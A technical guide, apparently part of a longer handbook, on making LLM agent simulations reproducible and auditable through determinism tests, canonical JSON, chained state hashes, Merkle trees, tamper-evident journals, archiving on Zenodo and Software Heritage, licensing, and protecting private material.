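The calculation also shows that even a very small error rate can make a long run unlikely to match. If ReproFuse's 0.08% were the rate for every call, a run of 10,000 calls would have a 0.03% chance of matching on different GPU types. One mismatch is too little evidence to estimate the rate reliably, but a few hundred matching comparisons can't rule out a rate high enough to cause this problem. Long simulations therefore need a method that fixes the order of every addition, as well as recorded responses in case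 that method fails.

### Testing the setup before a long run

A short test can reveal most problems before the authors use 120 GPU-hours. They take perhaps 100 prompts from a trial run and process each one twice alone and once in a batch with other requests. If the two solo replies differ, batching is not the cause, and the authors should look for an unset seed or a changed prompt. If only the batched reply differs, the deterministic mode is not working.

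The prompts need realistic and varied lengths. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that, in one model, batching had no effect on 512-token texts, even though the engine had no deterministic mode. At 384 tokens, batching had an effect in batches of 8 and 16 but not in batches of 32. Anyone who tested only 512-token prompts would have wrongly concluded that the setup was deterministic.

Authors should compare the full prompts as well as the replies, because a chat template can change the prompt. Llama 3.2's template, for example, inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests past midnight, up to 37.6% of the prompts that should have produced identical replies across GPUs produced different ones solely because the date had changed. They then held the date constant.

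The release should include the test prompts and their expected replies. With these, a replicator can check in a few minutes whether a rented machine matches the original hardware before starting the full simulation.

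## Recording checksums of the simulation's state

To check that a whole run matches the original, a replicator has to compare the states of the two runs step by step, because a short test can show only that a rented machine gives the expected replies to 100 prompts. Full copies of every state can take up a lot of space, so the program records a checksum of the state at each step instead. A 15-day run with one step per simulated minute has 21,600 steps, and a file with two hashes for each step takes up about 3 MB.

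At every step, the program does the following:

1. It collects the chosen fields of the state, always at the same point, such as in the evening after the harvest.
2. It writes them in a canonical form, a format that allows only one way of writing the same data.
3. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the resulting bytes.
4. It adds the step number and the hash to a file.

Every common programming language can compute SHA-256, so most of the work goes into choosing the fields and the format.

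### Choosing the fields

The checksum should cover the whole state and nothing else. If it leaves out a relevant field, such as the position in the random stream, it can miss a difference between two states.

If a checksum includes a field that doesn't affect the simulation, identical runs can appear to differ. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained small neural networks on two control tasks and kept a hashed record of every training update. The hash first included a counter and a label that had no effect on training, so identical training runs got different hashes. Liu then limited the hash to the step number, the gradient (the computed change to the network) and the network's parameters before and after the update, and equivalent runs then had equal hashes.

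*Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of debugging in multi-agent systems, is a useful guide to what to leave out of the hash. Its replay method has to reproduce the agents' messages, their logical state, control decisions and the order of events, but not memory addresses, network delays, the exact interleaving of threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) or the clock time. Any of these excluded items still belongs in the hash if it can influence the run. For example, if a prompt tells an agent the time, the time is part of the state.

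Which fields to hash also depends on what the hash is for. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a system that logs the work of coding agents, rebuilds the project's state from the log, and compares its hash with a stored one. The published code hashes the project's creation time but leaves out run metadata and the stored hash itself, since a hash can't cover its own value. Including the creation time does no harm when someone checks a log against itself, because the time comes from the log, but two separate projects with identical tasks would get different hashes.

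Authors can test their choice by changing one field of a saved state at a time and checking that the hash changes. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), all 45 such edits changed the hash. The test can't detect a field the program never saved, so authors also need to compare the saved fields with their list of everything the run depends on.

### Writing the state in canonical form

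Suppose the program replays the first two days of the grain store twice and saves the state each time. The first file looks like this:

```json
{"store": 15, "rng_draws": 4,
 "notes": {"A": "B broke the rule.", "B": "Store is low."},
 "messages": [{"id": "9f2c", "from": "A", "to": "B",
               "deliver": 3, "text": "You took three."}],
 "saved_at": "2026-10-05T09:14:02Z"}
```

The second describes the same world:

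```json
{"saved_at": "2026-10-06T16:40:55Z",
 "messages": [{"id": "41d7", "to": "B", "from": "A",
               "text": "You took three.", "deliver": 3}],
 "notes": {"B": "Store is low.", "A": "B broke the rule."},
 "rng_draws": 4, "store": 15.0}
```

Both files are in JSON, a common text format for data. Their hashes differ, although both worlds have 15 sacks, the same notes, the same message and the same position in the random stream. Any one of these differences would be enough to change the hash:

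| Difference | First file | Second file | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key order | `store` comes first | `store` comes last | Sort the keys at every level |
| Number format | 15 | 15.0 | Use one fixed format |
| Timestamp | 5 October | 6 October | Leave it out |
| Random identifier | 9f2c | 41d7 | Number the messages in order of creation |

With these treatments and no optional spaces, both files become the same text, shown here on two lines:

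```
{"messages":[{"deliver":3,"from":"A","id":"m1","text":"You took three.","to":"B"}],
"notes":{"A":"B broke the rule.","B":"Store is low."},"rng_draws":4,"store":15}
```

*RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a canonical form of JSON, so authors do not have to invent their own rules for keys, spaces and numbers. Several open-source libraries support it, though the RFC is an informational document, not an official internet standard. The canonical form removes spaces between elements, sorts keys at every level, encodes the text in UTF-8 and writes each number in only one way, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and minus zero becomes 0. Values such as "not a number" and infinity cause an error.

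The format does not sort lists, because their order may matter. Authors should therefore sort any unordered collection, such as a Python set, before saving it. They should also check that the program's behavior never depends on the unsorted order, because if it does, sorting would hide a real difference between runs.

RFC 8785 treats every number as a 64-bit floating-point value, which represents whole numbers reliably only up to 9,007,199,254,740,991. NumPy's usual random generator stores its position as 128-bit numbers, so authors should save these as text. Otherwise, the canonical form would lose most of their digits. In the example, recording the number of draws is enough only because the seed is fixed and every draw advances the stream in the same way. Saving the generator's full internal state is safer.

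Sorting the keys in Python is not enough to produce JSON that follows RFC 8785. Python writes 15.0 where RFC 8785 requires 15, and dos Santos Filho's code adds a line break at the end, which changes every hash. Either form works if both runs use the same one, so the release should include the function that writes the bytes.

Authors have to decide which timestamps and identifiers to exclude from a checksum, since no general format can specify which of them matter. *Deterministic Narrative Gravity* (2026), a simulation of Iron Age villagers with language models, removes time fields before hashing its prompts and responses. The hashes then matched across repeated runs in the same environment, and across two H100 machines with different driver versions for one full session. An RTX 5080, a different type of GPU, produced different text in complex dialogues.

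Removing an identifier can break links between records, such as the link from a reply to the message it answers. Numbering the messages keeps these links intact. Identifiers can also affect how the simulation runs. *SenWorld* (2026), a simulation that generates test data for AI assistants, processes simultaneous events in order of type and then event identifier. If such identifiers were random, they could change the order of events, so the program would have to draw them from a seeded stream instead of removing them from the hash.

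Rounding numbers before hashing does not reliably hide tiny numerical differences. Two nearly equal values on either side of a rounding boundary will still give different hashes, and a small difference that rounding does hide may grow later. Where possible, the program should count in whole units, such as sacks or cents, and keep other numbers at full precision. Text should also stay exactly as it is, because a letter such as "é" has two encodings that look the same on screen but that a model may split into different tokens. RFC 8785 deliberately preserves the difference.

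### Chaining the hashes

With a separate hash for each step, two runs can differ for a while and then match again. To prevent this, the program can include the previous step's value in each new one:

c<sub>t</sub> = H(c<sub>t−1</sub> || H(s<sub>t</sub>))

Here s<sub>t</sub> is the state at step t in canonical form, H is the hash function, and || joins two values end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value c<sub>0</sub>. Each c<sub>t</sub> depends on every state up to step t, so once two runs differ, their chained values stay different. (Two different inputs could in theory give the same SHA-256 hash, but the chance is negligible.)

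The table compares two runs of the grain store, using only the number of sacks as the state. In the second run, agent B takes one fewer sack on day 2 and one more on day 3.

| Day | Store, first run | Store, second run | Separate hashes | Chained values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 | Match | Match |
| 2 | 15 | 16 | Differ | Differ |
| 3 | 14 | 14 | Match | Differ |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | Match | Differ |

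Someone who compared only the separate hashes for day 4 would miss the difference. Comparing the chained values exposes it and allows a binary search for the first step that differs. In the 21,600-step run, the replicator first compares the chained values at step 10,800. If they match, all earlier steps match too, and the first difference comes later. If they differ, the first difference came at that step or earlier. Each comparison halves the number of possible steps, so the replicator needs at most 15 comparisons to find the right one.

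A replicator with both files on one computer hardly needs the search, because comparing all 21,600 pairs of separate hashes takes a fraction of a second. The search saves time when each comparison is slow, for example when the values are stored in a remote archive. The chain's other advantage is that its last value covers the whole run in 64 characters, which fit easily in a paper.

After the first mismatch, however, the chain can't show whether the states became equal again. The program should therefore record both H(s<sub>t</sub>) and c<sub>t</sub> at every step. It should also save the latest chained value with each snapshot (a full copy of the state) so that it can continue the chain after a crash.

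### Finding the part that differs

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, can show which part of the simulated world differs, which a single hash of the state can't do. The program hashes each part of the state separately, then hashes the list of those hashes to get the root, a single value for the whole state. In the grain store simulation, the parts could be the store, each agent's notes, the undelivered messages and the random stream.

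Suppose the harvest on day 2 of a replay is two sacks instead of one. The roots and the hashes of the store differ, but the notes and messages still match. The replicator can rule out the agents' replies and check the harvest code. If the hashes of the random stream also differ, the random number generator is the likely cause.

In larger worlds, each part can have its own tree. With 1,000 agents arranged in pairs, pairs of pairs and so on, it takes about ten comparisons to find the one agent whose state differs. The program also saves time by recomputing only the branches that changed. The root replaces H(s<sub>t</sub>) in the chain.

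Even a tree of hashes can't show what the differing values were, because nobody can recover a state from its hash. SenWorld solves this by archiving a full snapshot at every frame. Saving one every simulated hour takes less storage, with 360 snapshots for the 15-day run. The replicator then starts from the last matching snapshot and replays at most 60 steps to see the state that differs.

### Earlier uses in games and software testing

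Game developers have used state checksums since at least the 1990s. *1500 Archers on a 28.8* (Bettner and Terrano, 2001) describes the multiplayer version of Age of Empires, a strategy game that had to work over slow modems. Sending the position and condition of every unit would have limited the game to about 250 moving units. Instead, each player's computer ran the entire simulation, and the computers exchanged only the players' commands. This method, known as lockstep, works only if every computer calculates the same game world. The developers computed checksums of the world, and the game stopped if one computer's simulation diverged from the others.

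Finding the cause of a mismatch was harder. In one of Bettner and Terrano's examples, a deer started in a slightly different place on one computer's map. It grazed differently, and minutes later a villager missed it with his spear and brought home no meat. The checksums then revealed a difference in the amount of food. Bettner and Terrano write that, however much of the game they covered with checksums, they always missed something, and they had to search 50 MB message logs. A mismatch at step 900 may therefore come from an earlier fault in a field that the hash leaves out.

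The developers also had to make every computer request the same number of random values. Choosing random background sounds, for example, could use up values and change the game. The same could happen in an AI simulation if a logging function drew from the world's random stream.

Later tools make mismatches easier to investigate. Sample code from Photon Engine, which makes networking software for games, reports the step and each player's checksum, and saves the game state. Pollard's *Cross-Platform Determinism* (2024) presents a tool that compares two saved states and shows the differences. However, the records must go back far enough to include the start of the problem. According to Iron Curtain's *Desync Detection, Recovery & Visual Prediction*, the strategy game engine OpenRA hashes its state every frame but keeps only seven frames for its error reports, which is often too few.

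Database developers use a related method called deterministic simulation testing. They run a whole system of servers in a simulation, inject faults such as lost connections, and reuse the seed to repeat any failure they find. According to S2's *Deterministic simulation testing for async Rust*, developers have to control the order of execution, random numbers, time, and external communication.

Checksums also test the simulation itself. The developers of FoundationDB, a distributed database, run about 1% of their simulations twice with the same inputs and compare the results, according to *testing distributed systems w deterministic simulation 2014*, a set of notes on one of their talks. They compare the "unseed", a random number that the program draws at the end of each run. If two runs with the same seed used different amounts of randomness, their unseeds will almost certainly differ. According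 to FoundationDB's *debug_determinism* (2022), 99 out of 100 mismatches come from uninitialized memory, which means that the program read a value before setting it. That is rare in Python, where a more likely cause is set elements that change order between runs.

Researchers can do the same before a long AI simulation by replaying one simulated day twice with the same recorded model responses and comparing the chains. If the chains differ, the world's own code is not deterministic, and the researchers can fix it before they pay for 15 days of model calls.

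### Testing a journal against tampering

Chained hashes can also reveal changes that someone makes to a log after the run. In *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in a world where agents move around a grid and compete for places and objects. Their journal contains the starting state, a record at the beginning of each tick (one step of the simulation) and the changes made during the tick. The state includes the agents' positions, memories, relationships and emotions, as well as queues and unfinished actions.

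A separate program rebuilds each state from the recorded changes. It checks the sequence numbers, the hashes of the state before and after each tick, and the chain that links the records. It also compares the rebuilt states with full saved copies, called checkpoints.

The main test used 12 scripted runs without a language model, 144 ticks in total. The program rebuilt all 156 checkpoints exactly, one for the start of each run and one for each tick. Chen and colleagues then deleted, duplicated, swapped and modified records, and cut off the ends of logs. They repeated some of the tests without a separately kept copy of the original final hash:

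| Change to the journal | With the original final hash | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All constructed corruptions | 1,332 of 1,332 rejected | Not reported |
| Log cut off after a complete tick | Rejected | 144 of 144 passed |
| Metadata edited and hashes recomputed | 12 of 12 rejected | 12 of 12 passed |

A log with its end cut off passes in the last column because the first 100 links of a chain are themselves a valid chain. An edited log can also pass, because SHA-256 needs no secret key and anyone who edits a record can recompute all the later hashes. Authors have to put the final hash somewhere they can't later change it, such as a publicly timestamped record, because anyone who can edit the log can also replace a hash stored in the same folder.

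The perfect rejection rate mainly shows that Chen and colleagues implemented the checks correctly, since any change to a record should break its hash chain. The test runs were short, averaging 12 ticks. A few live runs with language models also passed the replay check, but the longest completed run lasted only eight ticks. Chen and colleagues have not released their artifacts, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

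Their program also does less than a replay that reruns the world's code, because it applies the recorded changes without calling the model or the code that settles conflicts between agents. A journal can therefore pass even if the conflict code is wrong. In a separate test, an older version of that code let too many agents use an object in all 72 cases where demand exceeded capacity, and a journal of those events could still have been consistent.

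The journal excludes the world's fixed layout and configuration, separate text logs, and the state of the model and the random generators. In the grain store, someone could change the limit in the configuration file from two sacks to three after the run, and the journal would still pass. Agent B's breach on day 2 would then look like permitted behaviour. Authors can close this gap by computing the chain's starting value c<sub>0</sub> from the hashes of the configuration, the prompt files, the container image and, for an open-weight model, the model files. They should also add the random generator's state and the hash of each model response to the fields they hash at each step. If any of these items were changed later, the recomputed final hash would no longer match the recorded one.

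## Archiving and licensing the release

A recorded hash is useful only as long as readers can find it and the files it covers. Most AI studies publish their files on a hosting site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, where a repository's owner can delete it, make it private, rewrite its history or move a tag to another commit. Links in old papers then fail or lead to different files. Hosting companies also close services. Google shut down its code-hosting site in 2016, and in 2020 Bitbucket removed every repository that used Mercurial, an alternative to Git.

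In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) tried to merge 6,387 pairs of code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub to see how often they conflicted. They could not obtain the code for 451 pairs (7%), which happens when owners delete a branch or make a repository private.

An archive commits to keeping a fixed copy and gives it a permanent identifier, usually a DOI (digital object identifier). The DOI leads to a page about the item, and the archive updates the link if that page moves. DataCite, an organisation that registers DOIs for research data, explains in its guide *Delete Draft Records* that archives can delete a draft DOI but not a registered one. The survival of the files still depends on the archive. If it has to remove them, the DOI should lead to a "tombstone", which DataCite's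 *Best Practices for Tombstone Pages* describes as a page with the full citation, the DOI and the reason for the removal.

### Depositing the files

Authors tag the commit that produced the results, for example as `v1.0`, and record the commit's identifier in case someone later moves the tag. They can then archive the code in two places, each of which preserves different material.

Software Heritage, launched in 2016 by the French research institute Inria, is a non-profit archive of public source code. It copies whole repositories with their history, and anyone can ask it to save one. Its identifiers contain a hash of the archived content, so a replicator can verify the files by recomputing the identifier, without having to trust a registry.

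Zenodo is a free archive for research files of any kind, run by the physics laboratory CERN. It integrates with GitHub and Software Heritage, according to Invest in Open Infrastructure, which catalogues research services. Once authors connect a GitHub repository, Zenodo automatically archives each new release and gives it a DOI. It saves a ZIP file of the code at the release's tag, without the history or any other repositories that the project links to. Authors should therefore open the file and check that nothing needed is missing.

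The larger files go into a Zenodo record that the authors fill by hand. For the invented run with a 70-billion-parameter model, and a world that saves a snapshot every hour for 15 days, the release could look like this:

| Item | Size | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Code at the tagged commit | Small | Software Heritage and Zenodo |
| Configuration, prompts, initial state | Small | Zenodo |
| Logs, recorded responses, state checksums | 5 GB | Zenodo |
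| 360 snapshots, packed into one file | Depends on the world | Zenodo |
| Container image | 20 GB | Zenodo |
| Model weights | 140 GB | Original site, or Zenodo with extra space |

A Zenodo record can hold up to 100 files and 50 GB, according to its help page *Manage files*. The 360 snapshots would exceed the file limit, so the authors have to pack them into fewer files. They should pack files for different purposes separately, because someone who only wants to recompute a table needs the 5 GB of logs but not the 20 GB image.

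According to *Manage storage quota*, users can create any number of records under 50 GB, and each user has an extra 150 GB to distribute among larger ones. Depositing the model weights would use 90 GB of that allowance. The weights are worth depositing if their licence allows it and the original download might disappear.

Figshare, a similar archive, gives free accounts 20 GB of storage and allows 500 files per item, according to its *Account Limits*. That is enough for most logs but not for the logs and the container image together.

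Zenodo keeps two replicas of each file on different disk servers and makes a daily backup about 3.5 km away, according to its page *Infrastructure*. It keeps data for as long as CERN exists, according to IPBES, an intergovernmental biodiversity body that uses the archive. CERN dates from 1954 and has experiments planned for more than 20 years ahead, so a release is likely to last longer on Zenodo than on most project websites. A second copy elsewhere is still sensible because the servers and the backup are in the same area.

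Zenodo's rules on generated text matter for a simulation because its log is mostly a model's replies. In *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?*, Zenodo treats AI-generated content as unsuitable if it has no verifiable basis in research by humans. Experiment logs should pass this test, but a folder of unexplained model output might look like what the rule is meant to exclude. The record's description should therefore state who ran the experiment, how they ran it, and which paper uses the logs.

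Replicators may have trouble downloading the release with a script. Guglielmetto-Chaleard and Hinge (2026) report in *Zenodo performance* that crawlers and AI systems have slowed the site, and that Zenodo may limit or block high-volume requests from programs that identify themselves only as "curl" or "python-requests". A script should send its own name and a contact address, download each file once, and keep a local copy.

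### Citing one version

Owners can change or delete a Zenodo record and its files without approval during the first 30 days, according to *Zenodo introduces a new way to manage and correct published records*, a notice from the European open-science organisation OpenAIRE. Zenodo's *Can I delete my record after publishing?* (2026) gives the same limit for deletion. After 30 days, Zenodo allows changes to files only in justified cases, such as copyright infringement or exposed personal data, and its staff review deletion requests. A tombstone page replaces any deleted record.

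The grace period lets authors fix a broken upload, but two people who use the same DOI three weeks apart may get different files. It is safer to treat the files as final from the first day and publish corrections as a new version. According to *Manage versions*, a new version is a separate record with its own files and DOI, linked to the earlier versions.

Zenodo also registers a DOI for the whole series, called the concept DOI. In the example in *What is DOI versioning?*, a program released as versions 1.0 and 1.1 has three DOIs, one for each version and one for both together. The concept DOI leads to the latest version, so a paper that cites it may send readers to logs that its authors never analysed. OpenAIRE advises citing the specific version. Figshare's base DOI also always leads to the most recent version, according to its *How versioning works*.

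Authors can reserve the DOI before they publish the record. This lets them include it in the paper and in the release's instructions before they upload the finished files.

Separate versions also keep later work from overwriting earlier results. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tested whether coding agents remember what they learned in earlier sessions. In version 2, a memory system that combined raw records with organised notes passed 95 of 180 tasks, and one that stored events word for word passed 89, which was not a significant difference. Singh then ran a new audit as version 2.1 and left the findings and files of release 2.0.5 unchanged. The later audit produced clearer results, but readers can still check the inconclusive first result.

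### The context-injection study

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, shows how much outsiders can do with well-organised logs. Serval gave language models a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step the model had to add one to a counter, copy a code, add two numbers, and recognise records it had seen before. With the main model, Qwen3-8B, the counter never failed in 20 runs, but it failed in all 20 when Serval inserted irrelevant text before every step.

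The release contains the logs of every episode and a script, `reproduce.sh`, that regenerates every number, table and figure in the paper without calling a model. A second, separately written script recomputes the most important numbers, which can catch a bug in the first. Serval also tested the procedure on a fresh copy in an empty directory. These steps only recompute results from the logs, so they don't need a GPU.

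The logs have already made it possible to find and correct a scoring mistake. The original scorer checked for errors in a fixed order and labeled each reply by the first one it found, so a reply with a wrong counter and a wrong sum counted only as a counter error. After an outside reviewer criticized this, Serval scored every part of each reply separately. In one condition, the model received a list of the codes it had already seen, and the old labels had hidden 38 of its 43 errors in copying codes and adding numbers. The list had therefore appeared to reduce such errors (p = 0.0002), but the effect disappeared under the new scoring (p = 0.71). Serval could make the correction without rerunning any episodes because the logs recorded the expected and actual replies.

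The paper refers readers to a GitHub repository and a tag but gives no DOI, so the release depends on the owner keeping both in place. Serval also did not record the checksums of the two largest models before the rented machine that held them was deleted. The models' names survive, but nobody can prove which files ran. Authors should therefore collect checksums and version numbers while the machine still exists, not when they write the paper.

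### Manifests and file checksums

A manifest lists the files in a release with their checksums. On Linux, these commands create one and then hash it:

```
find . -type f ! -name MANIFEST.sha256 -print0 | sort -z \
  | xargs -0 sha256sum > MANIFEST.sha256
sha256sum MANIFEST.sha256
```

The last line prints a single value that covers the whole release. A replicator first checks that value against the one in the paper and then runs `sha256sum -c MANIFEST.sha256`, which reports every file that is missing or has changed. It does not report extra files, so the replicator should also compare the number of files.

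If everything matches, the replicator has the same files that the authors listed, but those files could still be fabricated. Authors should also store the manifest's own hash, like the final hash of a journal, somewhere separate from the files it protects.

Archives compute their own checksums, usually with MD5, an older method. Zenodo stores two MD5 values for each file, one to detect changes made outside its software and the other to detect and repair damage on disk. It also displays the MD5 value beside the download link, as in the record of *Simulating Action-Bound AI Safety*, a small simulation of a robotic arm. Figshare also uses MD5 for its integrity checks. MD5 reliably detects a damaged download, but since 2004 researchers have known how to construct two different files with the same MD5 value. A dishonest author could prepare two such logs and later swap them. Nobody has constructed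 such a pair for SHA-256, so the authors' manifest should use it even if the archive provides MD5.

The first command above leaves the manifest out of its own list because writing the manifest's hash into the file would change that hash. Searching for a text that happens to contain its own SHA-256 value is possible in theory, but it would take far longer than any computer could run. Authors therefore put the manifest's hash in a separate file or in the paper.

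The same circular dependency arises if the paper prints the manifest's hash, because the manifest then can't cover the final PDF. Git has this problem too, because a commit's identifier is a hash that depends on every file in the commit. Serval's repository includes the paper, so the paper can't print the identifier of the commit that contains it. It gives the tag `v1.0-arxiv` instead, which Serval could choose in advance. A reserved DOI also avoids the problem, because the identifier the archive assigns doesn't depend on the files.

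### Showing that a plan or log existed by a certain date

A dated deposit lets readers check that the authors chose their analysis before they saw the results. Before the first run, the authors deposit a plan that states what they will measure, how many runs they will make and what result would count against their hypothesis. If they deposit only the plan's hash, they publish the plan afterwards so that anyone can hash it and compare the result with the deposited hash. They can also deposit the finished log, or its hash, before they analyse it, which shows that they did not edit it later to fit the paper.

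The date of a planning document has to come from someone other than the authors. Serval hashed eleven planning documents and amendments, and writes that a hash can show that a document has not changed but not when it was written. The dates come from its Git history, and Git takes them from the author's computer. According to that history, Serval committed one plan at 22:41 on 12 August 2026, and the first data followed at 23:58. Nothing suggests that these times are wrong, but anyone can set a computer's clock or choose a commit's date, and GitHub displays whatever date the commit contains.

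Serval reports that the test for its first main result took shape after three trial runs had been examined, and that the formal hash came only after the results table. The paper therefore does not call that test preregistered. Another sealed document contained the prediction that the two largest models would make no counter errors, but one of them made such errors in two of 20 runs. Because the prediction was already on record, readers can see that it failed.

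A dated plan also shows which planned tests were not run. Singh's plan for the DreamBench-SWE audit listed six comparisons in its main group, but three became impossible when memory systems failed an entry check. Singh kept all six in the statistical correction and counted the missing three as showing no effect. Without the plan, a reader who saw three successful comparisons would not know that six had been planned.

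An archive's server sets a record's publication date, so that date is better evidence of when a plan existed than a date on the author's computer. But Zenodo's grace period weakens this evidence, because an author could publish a plan, run the experiment, and replace the file within the month. Authors can avoid this suspicion by depositing the plan more than 30 days before the first run. They can also use a timestamping service, which signs a hash of the plan together with the time, or register the plan on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a research-sharing site that keeps dated, read-only copies.

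If the plan will be kept secret at first, a Zenodo record containing only its hash may be a poor choice. *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* excludes entries that contain only an abstract without access to the material described, and a reviewer might treat a bare hash the same way. The hash would fit better in the record of an earlier release or with a timestamping service.

Even a reliable deposit date can't show that the researchers hadn't already run the experiment privately. If they deposit only hashes, they could also deposit hashes of several plans and later reveal only the plan that fits the results. A public, numbered list of all their deposits would make that harder.

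### What happens without a licence

Copyright normally applies as soon as someone writes a program or a text. If the authors state no licence, other people have no general permission to copy, change or redistribute the files, even when anyone can download them. GitHub's terms let its users view a public repository and make a copy of it on the site, but they don't replace a licence. On Zenodo, the licence the authors choose determines how others may reuse the files.

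A replicator can read an unlicensed grain store program and describe what it does. Running it on another computer might be lawful under a research exception, depending on the country. But the replicator could not safely publish a corrected version, share a container image that includes the program, or deposit an annotated copy of the logs with a new paper, and other people would need these to check the replication. The replicator can ask for permission, but authors change jobs and stop answering, and every co-author or employer who owns part of the work may have to agree.

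### Licences for each part of the release

One licence rarely fits everything, so authors should state in the main instructions which licence covers which folder:

| Part | Common choice | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Code | MIT or Apache 2.0 | Code copied from other projects |
| Logs, data, documentation | CC BY 4.0 or CC0 | Text by other people |
| Model weights | The developer's own licence | Conditions on copies and modified versions |
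| Container image | Many licences at once | Source-code duties, GPU libraries |

Serval releases its code under MIT and its data under CC BY 4.0. The MIT licence lets others do almost anything if they keep the copyright notice, and Apache 2.0 also explicitly permits use of the contributors' patents. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) uses both, with MIT for a data format and Apache 2.0 for the program that reads it. CC BY requires users to credit the source, while CC0 gives up the author's rights as far as the law allows. Licences that exclude commercial use can cause trouble because many people who might repeat an AI safety study work for companies.

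**Model weights.** A model's licence determines whether people who download it may share copies. Serval used the Qwen3 family, which is licensed under Apache 2.0, so a replicator can deposit a copy. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 also permits copies, but anyone who distributes one has to include the licence and display "Built with Llama". People who train and publish a modified version have to begin its name with "Llama". Safety researchers need to check such conditions before releasing a model they trained to misbehave.

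Researchers who trained the model themselves also have to decide whether to release the training data. Hatta describes two frameworks for open models that differ on this. The Open Source AI Definition of October 2024 accepts a detailed description of the data in place of the data itself, whereas the highest class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework requires the raw datasets, intermediate checkpoints and logs. The law may allow researchers to release only a description, but a replicator who trains on similar data will get a different model. For this kind of study, publishing the finished weights matters more than publishing the training data.

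A container image contains hundreds of programs by other people. Many of the basic Linux tools are under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes a program to make its source code available. Hatta explains that this source code includes the scripts that control compilation and installation. Authors who publish the built image become distributors, while those who publish only a Dockerfile leave the distribution to Debian. Authors who distribute the image can meet the requirement by downloading the matching source packages from the dated Debian archive and adding them to the deposit.

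GPU libraries are not free software and have stricter terms. Nvidia's CUDA licence lets developers redistribute only the files it lists, mostly libraries that a finished program needs, and only as part of an application with substantial functions of its own. An image that also contains Nvidia's compiler and development tools may include files that are not on the list. Authors should build the published image on Nvidia's smaller runtime image and read the licence that came with their version of CUDA. If they are still unsure, they can leave the libraries out and have the Dockerfile download them from Nvidia, though Nvidia may later remove that version.

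The provider's terms also apply to replies from hosted models. Under the terms in force in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic left any rights in the outputs to the customer and had no general ban on publishing them, but both prohibited customers from using outputs to develop competing models. A log of several million replies could be used as training data, so its description should mention such a restriction. Providers often revise their terms, and a replicator may later find only the newest version, so authors should check the terms that applied on the days of the run and save a copy.

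It is also uncertain whether anyone owns a model's replies. The US Copyright Office holds that copyright does not protect text a machine wrote without enough human control, but other countries may decide differently. The logs still need a licence because they also contain prompts, role descriptions and code that people wrote.

A provider can't grant rights to text that someone else owns. If an agent in Emergence World read a newspaper article and quoted it in its notes, the newspaper would still own the article. Hatta gives three reasons why developers often can't redistribute training data, and all three can apply to logs with live data. The text may contain personal information, it may be copyrighted, or the law may have allowed the researchers to collect and analyse it but not to publish it. The researchers can often store the article's address, the time of access and a hash of the text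 instead. These are enough to recognise the same article, but not to replay the run, because a replay needs the words the agent saw.

### Material that should stay private

Some files would do harm if the authors published them, even under a suitable licence. Four kinds are common in AI safety simulations:

- personal data, such as a phone number that an agent found on the internet or a message from a human participant;
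- credentials, such as API keys and passwords;
- harmful prompts and replies, such as a text that reliably makes a model ignore its safety training;
- held-out test items, which lose their value once new models have trained on them.

Credentials are the simplest case because they have no scientific value. Authors should search the logs, the image and the entire Git history for them, since a deleted key remains in older commits, which Software Heritage would also archive. If a key has been public for even an hour, removing the file is not enough, and the owner has to revoke the key.

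Test items need to be kept from the agents being tested as well as out of training data. Each DreamBench-SWE task depends on a random string that the agent could learn only in an earlier session, and Singh kept the benchmark's files, hidden checks and solutions out of the agents' containers. Singh does not claim that the containers had no network access, so an agent might have found the answers online if they had been public. Random strings make it less harmful to publish the tasks later because the authors can generate new strings for the next round, although a model might still learn from the old tasks what kind of trap to expect.

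For the other kinds of material, authors usually edit the text, limit who can see it, or publish only a hash. Subramanian and colleagues instead gave readers labels derived from the text and a script to collect the text themselves.

| Method | What the replicator can do | What the replicator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Recompute most results, and replay if the authors edit all files consistently | The original checksums, and possibly the model's original replies |
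| Controlled access | Everything, after approval | Time, and any guarantee that someone will still approve requests |
| Hash only | Confirm that a copy obtained elsewhere is the original | Recomputation and replay |
| Labels and a reconstruction script | Recompute results from the labels | The chance to check the labels once the sources disappear |

Redaction does more damage to a simulation than to an ordinary dataset. Suppose an agent copies a real phone number from a website into its notes, and the authors replace it with "PHONE-1" in the published log. During a replay, the recorded website still supplies the real number, so the next prompt doesn't match the stored request and the replay stops. The authors have to replace the number in the website, prompts, replies and snapshots, then recompute the request hashes and state checksums. Replaying the edited files can confirm that the world's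 code works, but it can't reproduce the original run's checksums. An open-weight model may also reply differently to the edited prompt because the tokens have changed.

Authors can avoid most of this by filling the simulated world with invented people and phone numbers from the start. Where that is impossible, they should publish hashes of both the original and the edited version and let someone outside the team compare the two.

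**Controlled access** leaves the files intact, so it is the best choice for harmful prompts whose exact wording matters. The authors should state who decides on requests, what applicants must show and how long a decision takes. An institution should handle the requests in case the authors leave. Zenodo can hide files from the public, but it stores them unencrypted, allows its staff to view them under certain conditions and says this option is unsuitable for secret or confidential data.

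This warning is justified. Nicola Tarocco reports on Zenodo's blog that a configuration error in May 2026 gave some visitors access to other users' accounts for two days. The wrong person could have seen previews of restricted files from 221 records, and some previews did open, although nobody downloaded the files. Authors can encrypt a file before uploading it, but then someone has to keep the key for as long as replicators may need it.

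**Publishing only a hash** reveals the least, provided nobody can guess the content. A computer with a good graphics card can hash every ten-digit phone number in less than a minute and find the one that matches. Authors should therefore add a long random string to short or predictable data before hashing it, and keep that string with the original. A published hash keeps the authors from changing the file later without being detected, but a replicator can't use it to check the file's contents.

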